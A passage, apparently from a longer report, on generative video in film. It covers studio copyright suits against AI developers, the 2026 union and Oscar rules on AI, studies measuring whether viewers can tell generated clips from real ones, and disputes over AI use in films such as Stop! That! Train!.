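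Better controls may weaken the rule further. *Hell Grind*'s 3,000-word prompts might not give its makers much protection, because they are still prompts despite their length. The makers have a stronger claim to the scenes they laid out in Blender, because a person decided where everything stood.

### Lawsuits and licences

In their suits against AI developers, the studios object both to developers copying films and images to train models and to the models producing recognisable characters, such as Darth Vader, for paying users. A developer can address the complaint about output by blocking requests for those characters. If it lost on training, it might have to buy licences or train a new model.

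Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells an image and video generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Midjourney's main defence on training is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The case was still at the evidence-exchange stage in autumn 2026. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

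In June the court also ordered the studios to hand over some data about their own use of AI, but it rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged (Law360, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney was still seeking more in July, according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026). Doug Shapiro described a similar problem in 2024, in which a studio's own use of AI weakens its copyright claims.

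Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringements, and Midjourney argues that the same reasoning should protect it. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios replied in August that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. This dispute concerns what users do with the model, so winning it wouldn't settle whether Midjourney trained the model lawfully.

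A clear defeat for Midjourney on training would slow generated video more than any of the other rules could, since most leading video models presumably learned from large amounts of unlicensed footage. It wouldn't end generated video, because companies can film their own training data, as Ben Affleck's InterPositive did, and large studios can sell licences to each other. But the Lionsgate project suggests that one studio's library isn't enough, so prices would rise and new models would probably take longer.

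Chinese developers are harder to stop. The three studios sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the Hailuo video app, in September 2025, but it kept releasing models, including the highly ranked H3.

Within days of the launch of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, users were sharing clips of famous characters and of a rooftop fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that neither actor had filmed. Disney and Paramount first sent ByteDance legal demands instead of suing, and the studios' trade association told it to stop. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, and the model's successor, Seedance 2.5, still restricts the depiction of real people. The studios' pressure changed what users could make with Seedance 2.0 but didn't stop film-makers from using it, and by May the model was in use on *Hell Grind*.

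Disney has also tried selling permission to use its characters. In December 2025 it agreed to let users of OpenAI's Sora generate short clips with more than 200 of them for three years, though not with actors' faces or voices. It also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended a few months later because OpenAI closed Sora, not because of a copyright dispute, and Disney never made the investment. Another developer with a model that cost less to run than Sora could offer Disney similar terms, and Disney would then be paid for some of the generated clips that compete with its films.

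### What writers, actors and directors negotiated

The writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 produced the first AI clauses in their main Hollywood contracts. The writers' contract barred studios from treating an AI system as a writer or making a writer use one. Studios also had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The actors won the right to consent to, and be paid for, digital replicas (generated copies of a particular performer). A producer who used a replica had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*.

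Both unions replaced those contracts in 2026 with agreements that run for four years instead of three. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), the writers kept their 2023 protections, and a company that licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system must now notify the guild, which can ask for a meeting.

The clause is narrow. In the Writers Guild of America's contract text (2026), it covers paid licences to an unaffiliated company for training a "public-facing commercially available" system, and it requires the parties to discuss remuneration "if any". A model that a studio trains for its own use seems to fall outside the clause, and Lionsgate's custom model might have too. Netflix owns InterPositive, so training there wouldn't involve an unaffiliated company. The guild may request a meeting twice a year about a company's AI plans, which at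 least gives it a chance to hear about such models.

Actors approved their contract in June by more than 90%, on a turnout of about 19%, as Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported. The AI terms are much more detailed than the writers'. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets them out. Several close gaps in the 2023 rules:

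- Producers can now build a replica from the footage they shot for the film, without scanning the actor. The consent and pay rules apply to these replicas too.
- A producer may alter a performance without fresh consent only within the script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene. A later rewrite doesn't count.
- If an actor supplies a ready-made replica, the producer has to pay at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would have earned them.
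- Producers need consent to use a replica for dubbing into another language, which they didn't before. This starts with films that begin shooting in July 2027.
- During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that the actor could have refused to do.

These terms make replicas less attractive for saving money on actors. Actors can still agree to being replicated, and a star might be glad to sell a performance without having to be on set.

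Synthetic performers are a harder problem for the union because there is nobody to ask for consent. Tilly Norwood, from the producer Eline Van der Velden's company, is the best-known example. Many people expected the union to demand a "Tilly tax", which would require a producer to pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a non-starter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

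The union instead accepted commitments from producers, who say they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain first, and show that a replica of a real actor wouldn't do. If they break these commitments, the union can take them to arbitration and seek damages greater than a human actor's pay. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expected the process to take about a month.

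Nobody has defined "significant additional value". RedShark News (2026) reported that critics inside the union think the phrase is too vague to enforce. They may be right, but a studio with an expensive shoot scheduled can't be sure of winning a dispute either, and Crabtree-Ireland regards that uncertainty as a deterrent. The comparison with a replica is the most useful part, because the two can do nearly the same things on screen, but to use a replica a studio must get the consent of the person it copies and pay them.

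The definition has a bigger gap. According to the agents' summary, a synthetic performer passes for human, resembles no identifiable performer and is not voiced by a human. An AI-generated lead voiced by a hired actor would apparently not count. The producer would still pay the voice actor but would not need an on-camera actor for the role.

The directors' new contract also strengthens their authority over generated footage and sets up a training programme that employers pay for, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026). All three agreements slow the displacement of the people they cover. But the labour costs that generated video could most easily cut are those of carpenters and camera crews, who bargain separately, and effects artists, many of whom have no union contract. A studio that can't easily replace its actors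 might seek more of its savings from these workers.

### Duties to disclose

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" to disclose it. The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This might include a generated street in Paris, but presumably not a generated dragon.

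The duty is lighter for films. For an evidently artistic or fictional work, the maker only has to disclose that such content exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. A line in the credits may well be enough, so the Act will do little to slow studios down unless many viewers avoid films that carry it.

Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who makes an advert to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is steep for an advert as cheap as Kalshi's but trivial for a national campaign. Agencies can also avoid the requirement by generating adverts without people in them. The law has little effect on Hollywood because it applies to advertising and exempts trailers that use a synthetic performer as the film itself does.

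### The Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences began with a neutral rule in 2025. *Generative AI use won't stop films from winning an Oscar* (Crosby and McKenzie) paraphrases the Academy as saying that generative AI would "neither help, nor hinder" a film's chances. The Academy also said that voters should consider how far people remained at the centre of the work.

The Academy tightened its rules for the 2027 ceremony. A screenplay must have a human author, and the Academy can demand details of how a production used AI (Wellings, 2026, *Oscars say AI cannot win awards for acting and writing*). Only roles demonstrably performed by humans can win acting awards (Hannan, 2026, *AI & the Film Industry*). Film-makers may still use AI for effects and sound, so the rules allow the kind of film Jon Erwin makes, with real actors in generated surroundings.

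*Gods Don't Give Gifts* tested the Academy's rules for animated features, which were less explicit about AI. People wrote and voiced the film, but a model generated every image. Inquisitr reported that the Academy ruled in November 2026 that the film couldn't compete as an animated feature because the rules define animation as a human craft. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) lists 38 films and omits it. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that its producer intends to appeal.

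Although the ruling doesn't keep the film out of cinemas, it could affect what the large animation studios do, because Pixar and its rivals use Oscars to recruit artists and to sell films to adults. A studio that wants the prize now has a reason to keep animators, at least on the films it plans to enter, but this doesn't apply to the makers of low-budget children's series.

Hannan would like the industry to rate films by how much AI they use, alongside the existing age ratings. That would tell cinema-goers more than a line in the credits, but YouTube videos don't go through the film rating system.

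### Who has to follow the rules

Most of these rules constrain studios more than independent creators. Someone who generates a series alone and posts it on YouTube hasn't signed a contract with the actors' union, doesn't have to spend a month bargaining over a synthetic lead and isn't competing for an Oscar. Weak copyright also matters less to them, because a video that earns most of its money in a fortnight doesn't need decades of protection. Studios have to follow the rules or give up something they value. If the rules keep studios' costs high while outsiders' costs fall, studios could lose their audience faster and make fewer films, and union contracts would then protect fewer jobs.

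No one knows how much difference this makes. Viewers were already moving to YouTube before generated video was any good, and a month's delay over one role won't send many more there. Outsiders face rules too. They can't lawfully use Disney's characters without a licence, and a court order against a model's developer would affect everyone who relies on that model. Those who move upmarket also face the studios' rules, because cinema distributors and insurers usually want evidence that a producer owns the film, and a company that wants a well-known American actor generally has to sign the union's contract.

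Under the actors' agreement, pay for short vertical dramas made for phones is negotiable, and many of the usual terms don't apply. Chinese studios already generate these dramas very cheaply with AI. If Hollywood studios start making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for a meeting. If the two sides can't agree, the union may publish advice for actors negotiating on their own.

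## Can viewers tell? What controlled tests show

Viewers who can't spot generated video have to rely on credits and labels. To test whether people can spot it, researchers mix real and generated clips and ask which are which. In the main experiments published since late 2025, people did better than guessing, but usually not by much, and their success depended heavily on which model made the clip.

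Older results are a poor guide because the models have changed so much. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues found that people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes was near chance, but it predates nearly all the models discussed here. Early that year, according to HarrisX's *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test*, most US adults guessed wrong about five of eight videos. Only four of the eight came from Sora, so they must have mistaken at least one real video for AI.

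### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of generated clips that viewers correctly call generated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that they wrongly call generated. Judging whether viewers can tell the difference requires both rates. Someone who calls every clip generated has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, so they aren't telling the two apart. A viewer who catches only half the generated clips but rarely calls a real one generated must be seeing some difference.

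Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, and that these impressions vary along one bell curve for real clips and another for generated ones. The viewer answers "generated" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Suspicious people set a low threshold, which brings them more hits and more false alarms. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the viewer sets the threshold:

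d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means viewers can't tell real clips from generated ones at all. With equal numbers of each, a viewer who favors neither answer gets about 69% right at a d′ of 1 and 84% at a d′ of 2.

A study by Shykula and colleagues illustrates why both rates matter. They ran 232 sessions with volunteer students, mostly from technical universities, and estimated from the timing that about 118 people took part. In each session, a student judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, and could replay each one up to ten times. Ten clips came from DF26, the researchers' own set of clips of one person speaking, and 20 came from two older deepfake collections.

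The students caught 52.6% of the generated DF26 clips, which the researchers call barely above chance. But 50% is the right benchmark only for someone who also calls half the real clips fake. The students judged 76.0% of the real clips correctly, so their false-alarm rate was 24.0%:

d′ = z(52.6%) − z(24.0%) = 0.065 + 0.706 ≈ 0.77

That is weak but well above zero. The paper's title, *DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is too strong for the results as a whole. But the same students reached a d′ of about 1.35 on one of the older collections, so the new generators have made the task considerably harder.

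For one generator, the title is accurate. When LTX 2.3 continued the first frame of a real clip, students called the result fake 25.2% of the time, against 24.0% for real footage. That is a d′ of about 0.04, which means they barely distinguished these clips from real ones. But there were only 107 answers about the LTX clips, and the true rate at which students would call them fake could plausibly be as high as a third, which would put d′ at nearly 0.3. The test used a slimmed-down version of LTX that needed only three minutes per clip, yet it fooled people more often than much slower models did.

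### Runway's claim that 90% can't tell

Runway showed 1,043 people 20 clips each, ten real and ten generated. To make the generated clips, it gave its Gen-4.5 model the first frame of each stock video and generated one continuation on default settings, without replacing bad results. This makes the study more credible, since Runway sells the model and could have picked its best clips. Participants correctly identified 56.1% of the generated clips and 58.0% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.36.

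Runway's headline claim was that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference. That figure depends on its pass mark of 15 correct answers out of 20, which Runway chose because someone who guesses gets that many only about 2% of the time. But failing to reach 15 doesn't show that a person was guessing. A viewer whose true accuracy is 65% would fail about three-quarters of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 75% would fail nearly 40% of the time. Twenty clips are too few to identify which individual viewers can tell the difference.

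Ninety-nine of the 1,043 participants passed, or 9.5%. About 22 would be expected to pass if everyone had guessed, and about 83 if everyone had the average accuracy of 57.1%. So most of those who passed may have been ordinary viewers who got lucky. The results fit a population in which nearly everyone has a very slight ability to tell about as well as they fit one in which a small minority can tell and everyone else is guessing. Either way, the typical participant did only a little better than chance, which is an impressive result for Gen-4.5.

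### The other experiments

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test. In November 2025, 973 US adults each watched 18 silent, looping clips of everyday scenes such as cooking or melting glaciers. The AI-generated clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and the researchers had screened them for realism. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66 and no clear bias towards answering "real" or "AI-generated".

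Participants also predicted their own scores, and their average prediction of 61.9% was almost exactly right. They rated themselves above average, at about the 63rd percentile of American adults. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence among the weakest viewers, but luck probably accounts for much of it. Even if everyone were equally good, scores on 18 clips would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figure was just under 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably average viewers who were unlucky, and for them 59% was a sensible guess.

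Sarfraz and colleagues tested 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Each judged the same 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, which lasted 8 to 12 seconds and showed film-like scenes, historical footage or natural environments. Designers had made several versions of each generated clip and kept the best. Participants were right 60% of the time, catching about 57% of the generated clips and wrongly flagging 36% of the real ones. The researchers report a bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but by their own figures participants answered "AI-generated" for only about 46% of clips, which suggests, if anything, a slight bias towards assuming that clips were real.

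Expert-like viewers did better. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test set, RA-Bench, from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Nine models generated new versions from each clip's first frame. Twenty reviewers then labelled the videos real, generated or uncertain. They correctly labelled 60.3% of the generated videos and 71.9% of the real ones, and called 22.8% of the real ones generated. That makes d′ about 1.0, whether "uncertain" is counted as "generated" or "real". Each of the nearly 18,000 videos was judged three times, so each reviewer made about 2,700 judgments on average, far more practice than an ordinary viewer gets.

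Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people in a laboratory. In the detection part of the experiment, each person watched 20 five-second clips once and judged whether each was AI-generated. Veo 3.1 had made half of the clips, and none of the 20 showed an identifiable person. Participants were right 66.4% of the time.

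| Test | Viewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1,043 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | 64% | 31% | 0.85 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |

(Xue and colleagues averaged d′ over individuals. The other values are worked out from the pooled rates, which usually gives a slightly lower figure.)

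The table shows that a hit rate alone can mislead. The DF26 students had the lowest hit rate of the six groups, but they were better at telling real clips from fake ones than Runway's participants, who caught more fakes mainly because they were more inclined to call any clip fake. The tests used different clips, models and people, so the differences between rows are not a reliable ranking of the viewers or the models.

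### Which clips are hardest to spot

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether image-to-video clips are easier to spot than text-to-video clips. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants caught 79% of image-to-video clips, 43% of text-to-video clips, and 49% of clips made by outpainting, which extends a real video beyond the edges of its frame. In DF26, students caught about 35% of image-to-video clips and 47% of text-to-video clips from the three models that worked in both modes.

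The most likely explanation is that Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each technique: Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video, Lightricks' LTX-Video for image-to-video and Alibaba's Wan VACE for outpainting. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the technique from that of the model, and Veo 3 may simply have been better than that version of LTX. Shykula and colleagues compared text-to-video and image-to-video within the same model, so their result is the better guide. Their result also makes sense, because a real first frame gives the model a real face and real lighting to copy. But the advantage came entirely from LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2. Starting from a real frame made no clear difference with the third model, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5.

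The choice of model matters at least as much as the technique. On RA-Bench, reviewers caught 75.8% of the clips from the open model OmniWeaving (d′ of about 1.4), but only 45.1% of Kling's and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0 (d′ of about 0.5), the model behind *Hell Grind*. Even reviewers who had judged thousands of clips missed most of Seedance 2.0's. None of these tests included its successor, Seedance 2.5, or Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, and clips from these newer models would probably be even harder for viewers to detect.

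A model can rank high on a leaderboard and still make clips that viewers recognize as fake. Of the seven models in DF26, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest score from voters at Artificial Analysis, yet students caught 76.5% of its clips, the highest rate for any of the seven. LTX 2.3, whose clips students caught least often, scored about 100 points lower with voters. Perhaps voters like a polished look that people hunting for fakes treat as a clue. One participant in the eye-tracking experiment by Shi and colleagues gave "Everything looks too perfect" as a reason for suspicion.

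Viewers also find some subjects easier to judge than others. Runway's participants did best on faces, hands and human actions, with 58% to 65% correct. They got 45% to 47% right on animals and architecture, which means they labelled real clips as generated more often than they did the generated clips. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants mistook real nature footage for AI about half the time. They did better with film-like scenes, where they identified text-to-video clips 55% of the time, though that figure is based on only two clips. Shi and colleagues' participants got 62.0% right on stock-style footage of subjects such as wildlife and food, compared with 70.8% on physics demonstrations, in which an impossible event can give the clip away.

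It isn't surprising that generated scenery fools viewers more easily than generated people, since they have spent their whole lives watching other people and far less time studying how waves break. This suits Hollywood's current use of the technology, which puts generated surroundings behind filmed actors. But viewers can also miss generated people, as they did in DF26, where every clip showed a person talking.

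Film-makers can also do better than these averages suggest, because they choose their takes. Liang and colleagues identified 633 generated clips that all five reviewers who saw them called real. If every clip from a given model had been equally convincing, chance would have produced only about 150, so some clips are much more convincing than others from the same model. Roughly one in eleven clips from Kling and Seedance 2.0 fooled all five reviewers. A team that generates dozens of takes for every shot has a fair chance of getting one this convincing, although it also has to consider the acting and the story when choosing.

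### Second looks, training and software

Viewers seem to judge a clip better when they watch it again. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people watched each five-second clip twice before judging it and were right 78.4% of the time. That is a d′ of about 1.6 if their two kinds of error were about equally common. Participants in the earlier experiment, who saw each clip once, were right 70.8% of the time on the same kind of physics scene from the same model.

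The comparison is suggestive but not firm, because the participants and the method of selecting scenes differed, and the earlier figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The students in DF26 also did poorly despite being able to watch each clip ten times, as did Runway's participants, who had ten seconds to study five seconds of video. A second look may help more with physics demonstrations than with videos of a person talking.

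The eye tracking suggests how a second viewing could help. In one generated clip, juice pours from a glass dispenser into a tumbler, but the level in the dispenser never drops. On the first viewing, people mostly followed the stream of juice. On the second, more of them looked at the level. Shi and colleagues think that people first look at whatever is most eye-catching and begin checking for errors on the second viewing. Cinema-goers normally see a shot once, and the next one replaces it before they can check anything.

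Most of the evidence on training people to spot AI-generated content comes from still images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts employed by the US government judged images before and after a 30-minute lesson, in which an expert pointed out patterns in seven real images and 50 generated ones. Their judgments improved, but *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of generated faces, describes the gains from earlier attempts at training as modest and inconsistent across studies.

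It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to video. An analyst can study a badly drawn hand in a photograph for as long as needed, but in a film it may be visible for only half a second. Video also contains motion, which gives a trained viewer more to check. Any list of telltale flaws will go out of date as developers fix them, so audiences would need to keep retraining, and few people will do that just to watch films.

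Software detectors are no more dependable, at least on clips from models they haven't seen before. Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it rates a random generated clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% means guessing. ReStraV, the detector presented in *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening* (Internò, Geirhos and colleagues, 2025), scored 98.6% on its own benchmark but only 59.3% on the clips that Liang and colleagues made with Wan 2.2. Nine other detectors scored between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26. Retraining can help a great deal. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on HunyuanVideo clips, its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, although retraining it on Wan 2.2 clips instead brought little improvement overall. Ordinary file handling also makes detection harder. When Liang and colleagues recompressed and shrank their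 clips, cut the frame rate and added a news badge, the share of generated clips that five detector set-ups caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. But software does pick up some traces that people miss. Three detectors scored between about 80% and 84% on the LTX 2.3 clips that students couldn't tell from real ones.

### From a clip to a film

None of these experiments asked people to judge a story or an edited scene, in which shots have to match each other. The clips in the six tests above lasted at most 12 seconds where the researchers reported a length, and Shykula et al., Xue et al. and Sarfraz et al. all removed the sound. A film gives viewers many more clues to judge by, along with many more distractions.

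Two smaller studies did include sound. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ASMR videos, which aim to produce a pleasant tingling through quiet sounds such as tapping and slicing. Some clips lasted more than 20 seconds. Ten annotators, including some researchers who work on video generation, got 87.5% right, and 81.25% when the generated clips came from Veo 3.1 Fast. The best AI model tested as a judge got about 71%.

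Those are the highest human scores in any of these tests, but sound may not be the reason. The annotators heard audio only where a clip had it, and the other three models normally produce silent video, so annotators could have identified those clips by the missing soundtrack. Veo 3.1 Fast generates sound, and its clips were the hardest to spot. ASMR videos also consist largely of close-ups of hands and materials, where small errors are easy to see.

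*Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested sound more directly. Its 36 observers were given a real and a synthetic example, one after the other, and had to say which was which. The study varied what they could see and hear. Observers did best when they could see the picture and worst when they had only the sound. Eye tracking suggested that they noticed errors in how living things moved more than errors in texture. Being able to compare two examples makes the task easier. At a d′ of 0.77, an unbiased viewer gets about 65% right when judging clips singly and about 71% when choosing between two. Cinema audiences can't make this comparison, because they have no filmed version of a generated shot.

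There is little direct evidence about how a video's length affects detection. Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Davodi and colleagues as showing that people's ability to recognise generated video varies with its length. That experiment also used clips, so it doesn't show how well people would recognise generated video over two hours.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of what to expect, and it differs between films with a few generated shots and films made entirely with AI. Suppose a film has 1,000 shots, 50 of them generated, and a viewer judges each one as well as the DF26 students did. The viewer would correctly flag about 26 generated shots and wrongly flag about 228 filmed ones. Nine out of ten suspicions would be mistaken, so a studio could mix in generated shots without much risk that an individual viewer would identify them. (Online communities may catch more than individuals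 do, as *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) suggests.)

The false-alarm rate might be even higher for studio films, which have artificial lighting, heavy colour correction and often CGI. Researchers used stock footage, news clips and similar recordings as their real examples. Recent exposure to generated video may also make people more suspicious. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, those who first watched videos clearly labelled as AI-generated had more doubts about real ones than a control group did.

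A film made entirely with AI gives viewers many chances to notice. If the evidence from each shot were independent and a viewer combined it perfectly, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of shots. At 0.77 per shot, d′ would reach about 3.4 after 20 shots, enough to judge correctly more than 95% of the time whether the whole sequence was generated. At six seconds a shot, 20 shots last two minutes, so a viewer who can barely judge a single clip might still recognise a generated feature in that time.

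Real viewers won't do as well as that. Nobody combines evidence perfectly, and shots from the same model share the same strengths, so a viewer who misses the problem in one shot is likely to miss it in the next. Adding shots also doesn't help when each provides no evidence, as was nearly the case with the LTX 2.3 clips. Pooling several people's answers has a similar limit. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a study of manipulated videos with sound, combining ten judgments per video made the results more stable but couldn't identify manipulations that most people had missed.

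A long generated film can also fail in ways that a single clip can't, such as when a character's face changes between scenes. These tests use standalone clips, so they don't measure how often viewers would notice such failures. The results therefore probably apply more to establishing shots than to scenes with recurring characters.

A story might make viewers less observant, though. Before the detection task, Shi and colleagues had their participants watch other clips normally and describe what happened. In one generated clip, a single stick in the apparatus becomes two just as a burning stick pops a balloon. People who were following the action looked mainly at the balloon, while people who were trying to spot generated clips looked more at the sticks. All the accuracy figures in these experiments come from people who knew that some of the clips were generated and whose only task was to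 find them.

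## How AI use is noticed in released films

Cinema audiences follow the story instead of looking for fakes, so they are less likely than test participants to notice a generated shot. They also expect effects, and if a train looks odd in a disaster comedy, they may attribute it to a low budget. Viewers rarely see a generated shot in isolation, and film-makers adjust its colour and contrast to match the filmed shots around it.

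Other differences make AI use easier to notice. A film is long and shows the same faces repeatedly, and lips have to match speech. People watching at home can pause and go back. Films also list their suppliers in the credits, so a viewer who recognises the name of an AI effects company can infer that AI was used without spotting it on screen.

It's unclear how these effects balance out. Released films are the best guide, but a biased one, because the only known cases are generated shots that someone noticed or disclosed.

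### *Ice Cream Man*

Viewers at early screenings of Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* thought AI had made the cartoons its characters watch, which are in the style of the old Fleischer studio, and an illustrated flashback that explains the villain's origins. The A.V. Club reported that a review on the Reddit forum r/horror complained of "excessive use of AI". Dark Horizons' *"Ice Cream Man" AI Use Sparks Controversy* attributes much of the suspicion to the film's credits, which named Dark Half, a company that specialises in AI effects.

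Cartoon Brew's *Eli Roth Confirms ‘Ice Cream Man’ GenAI Use* reports that Polygon then published an interview in which Roth said he had drawn the frames and movement cycles himself, with animators helping to make them more fluid. "I have an animation background, and I drew it," he said. The next day he told Polygon that he had misspoken and that AI was used "in a very small portion of a few scenes". He didn't say which scenes, or how the AI material and drawings were combined.

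One viewer's account suggests that the picture alone could reveal the use of AI. In *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026), Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old graduate, says he realised during an August screening that the segment was AI. He found it "somehow both repetitive and different every time". This fits what a video model would do to this kind of cartoon, since animators traditionally repeat a movement by reusing the same drawings, while a model may produce slightly different ones each time. But Rampe was speaking three months later, when he already knew he was right.

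The case also differs from the experiments in what viewers had to judge. They were deciding whether a person or an AI had drawn the cartoon, which nobody could have mistaken for camera footage.

### *Stop! That! Train!*

*Stop! That! Train!*, a disaster spoof starring RuPaul, opened on 12 June 2026. Gloria Cook, a freelance effects artist, had started speculation that the film used AI with a Letterboxd review calling it one of the most conspicuous uses of AI she had seen in a film. The A.V. Club's *Stop! That! Train! director says Stop! Those! AI! Accusations!* sets out her evidence. In the trailer, the train's windows changed in size and number. The end credits listed a company called Acme AI first among the effects companies. The film's IMDb page listed 26 compositors, who combine images, but no CG artists, who would have made those images. Cook added that she couldn't say for sure that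 the film used AI.

The director, Adam Shankman, replied on Instagram that people had made every shot and that there were "a sum total of ZERO shots conceived by AI". TheWrap's *‘Stop! That! Train!’ Director Adam Shankman Denies Use of Generative AI* (2026) pointed out that the Acme credit might refer to planning work done before the shoot. But a Village Voice article quoted by Out had already named Acme as the film's "VFX and AI partner".

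Shankman had in fact told a magazine about the AI before he issued the denial. In Xtra's *‘Stop! That! Train!’ director Adam Shankman says the movie used AI*, he says that one or two shots of the train were AI and that the view out of the windows "is mostly AI". After Xtra published the interview, the distributor, Bleecker Street, gave a narrower account. It said the effects team had used AI tools in three moments, once to change the angle of filmed footage outside the windows and twice to fit a CGI train into filmed exteriors. (It wrote "2 frames", which would last a twelfth of a second, so it presumably meant shots.)

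Those accounts don't quite match, and whether the denial was false depends on what "conceived" means. The A.V. Club concluded that Shankman had at best lied by omission. Cook was right that the film used AI, but she may have overestimated how much, because Bleecker Street says artists built the train with traditional CGI and the production hired hundreds of them. The changing windows could have come from the AI step or from a cheap 3D model.

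### Other films, and uses that nobody spotted

Complaints about David Fincher's *Cliff Booth* began on 19 November 2026, after early screenings. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the film-maker Patrick Tomasso listed faces that changed mid-scene, odd physics, garbled fine lines, and AI-made signs, fire and traffic. The trailer seemed to show two people on a wagon holding the reins of horses that were behind them. The film also credits a "generative consultant", according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* (2026).

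Fincher confirmed some of it within about a week. Фильм Про, citing Variety, reports that when an actor looked best in one take and spoke the line best in another, he joined the two and had AI adjust the lips. He admitted that a few shots were still imperfect and expected to fix them. Combining takes this way could explain some of the changing faces, but not the signs, fire or traffic, which remain allegations. Netflix is putting the film in cinemas a month before streaming it, so most viewers haven't yet had the chance to pause it.

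Viewers were noticing AI images by 2024. Axios' *Hollywood's AI disclosure dilemma* (2024) describes fans of *True Detective* spotting AI-made posters in the background. It also describes a Netflix documentary, *What Jennifer Did*, that appeared to include AI-made or altered pictures. Still pictures are easier to check than video because they don't move.

Some uses would probably have stayed hidden if the makers hadn't mentioned them. Jon Peddie Research thinks viewers would not have detected the AI in the building collapse in *El Eternauta* if Ted Sarandos hadn't announced it. According to Hannan, the public learned from an interview with the editor of *The Brutalist* that AI had improved the actors' Hungarian accents. That use changed the film's sound, not its video, and few people outside Hungary could have judged the accents.

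About 300 Netflix titles have used generative AI, while The A.V. Club names four recent Netflix films that have faced accusations of using it. This suggests that most use goes unnoticed, but the comparison doesn't give a fair detection rate, because uses such as early concept images leave nothing on screen to detect.

Danny Boyle said that *Ink*, one of the four, contained "about 30 seconds" of AI images, which he used to animate photographs (Murphy, 2026, *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'*). That figure at least gives critics something specific to check, unlike Roth's "very small portion".

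### How a group investigates

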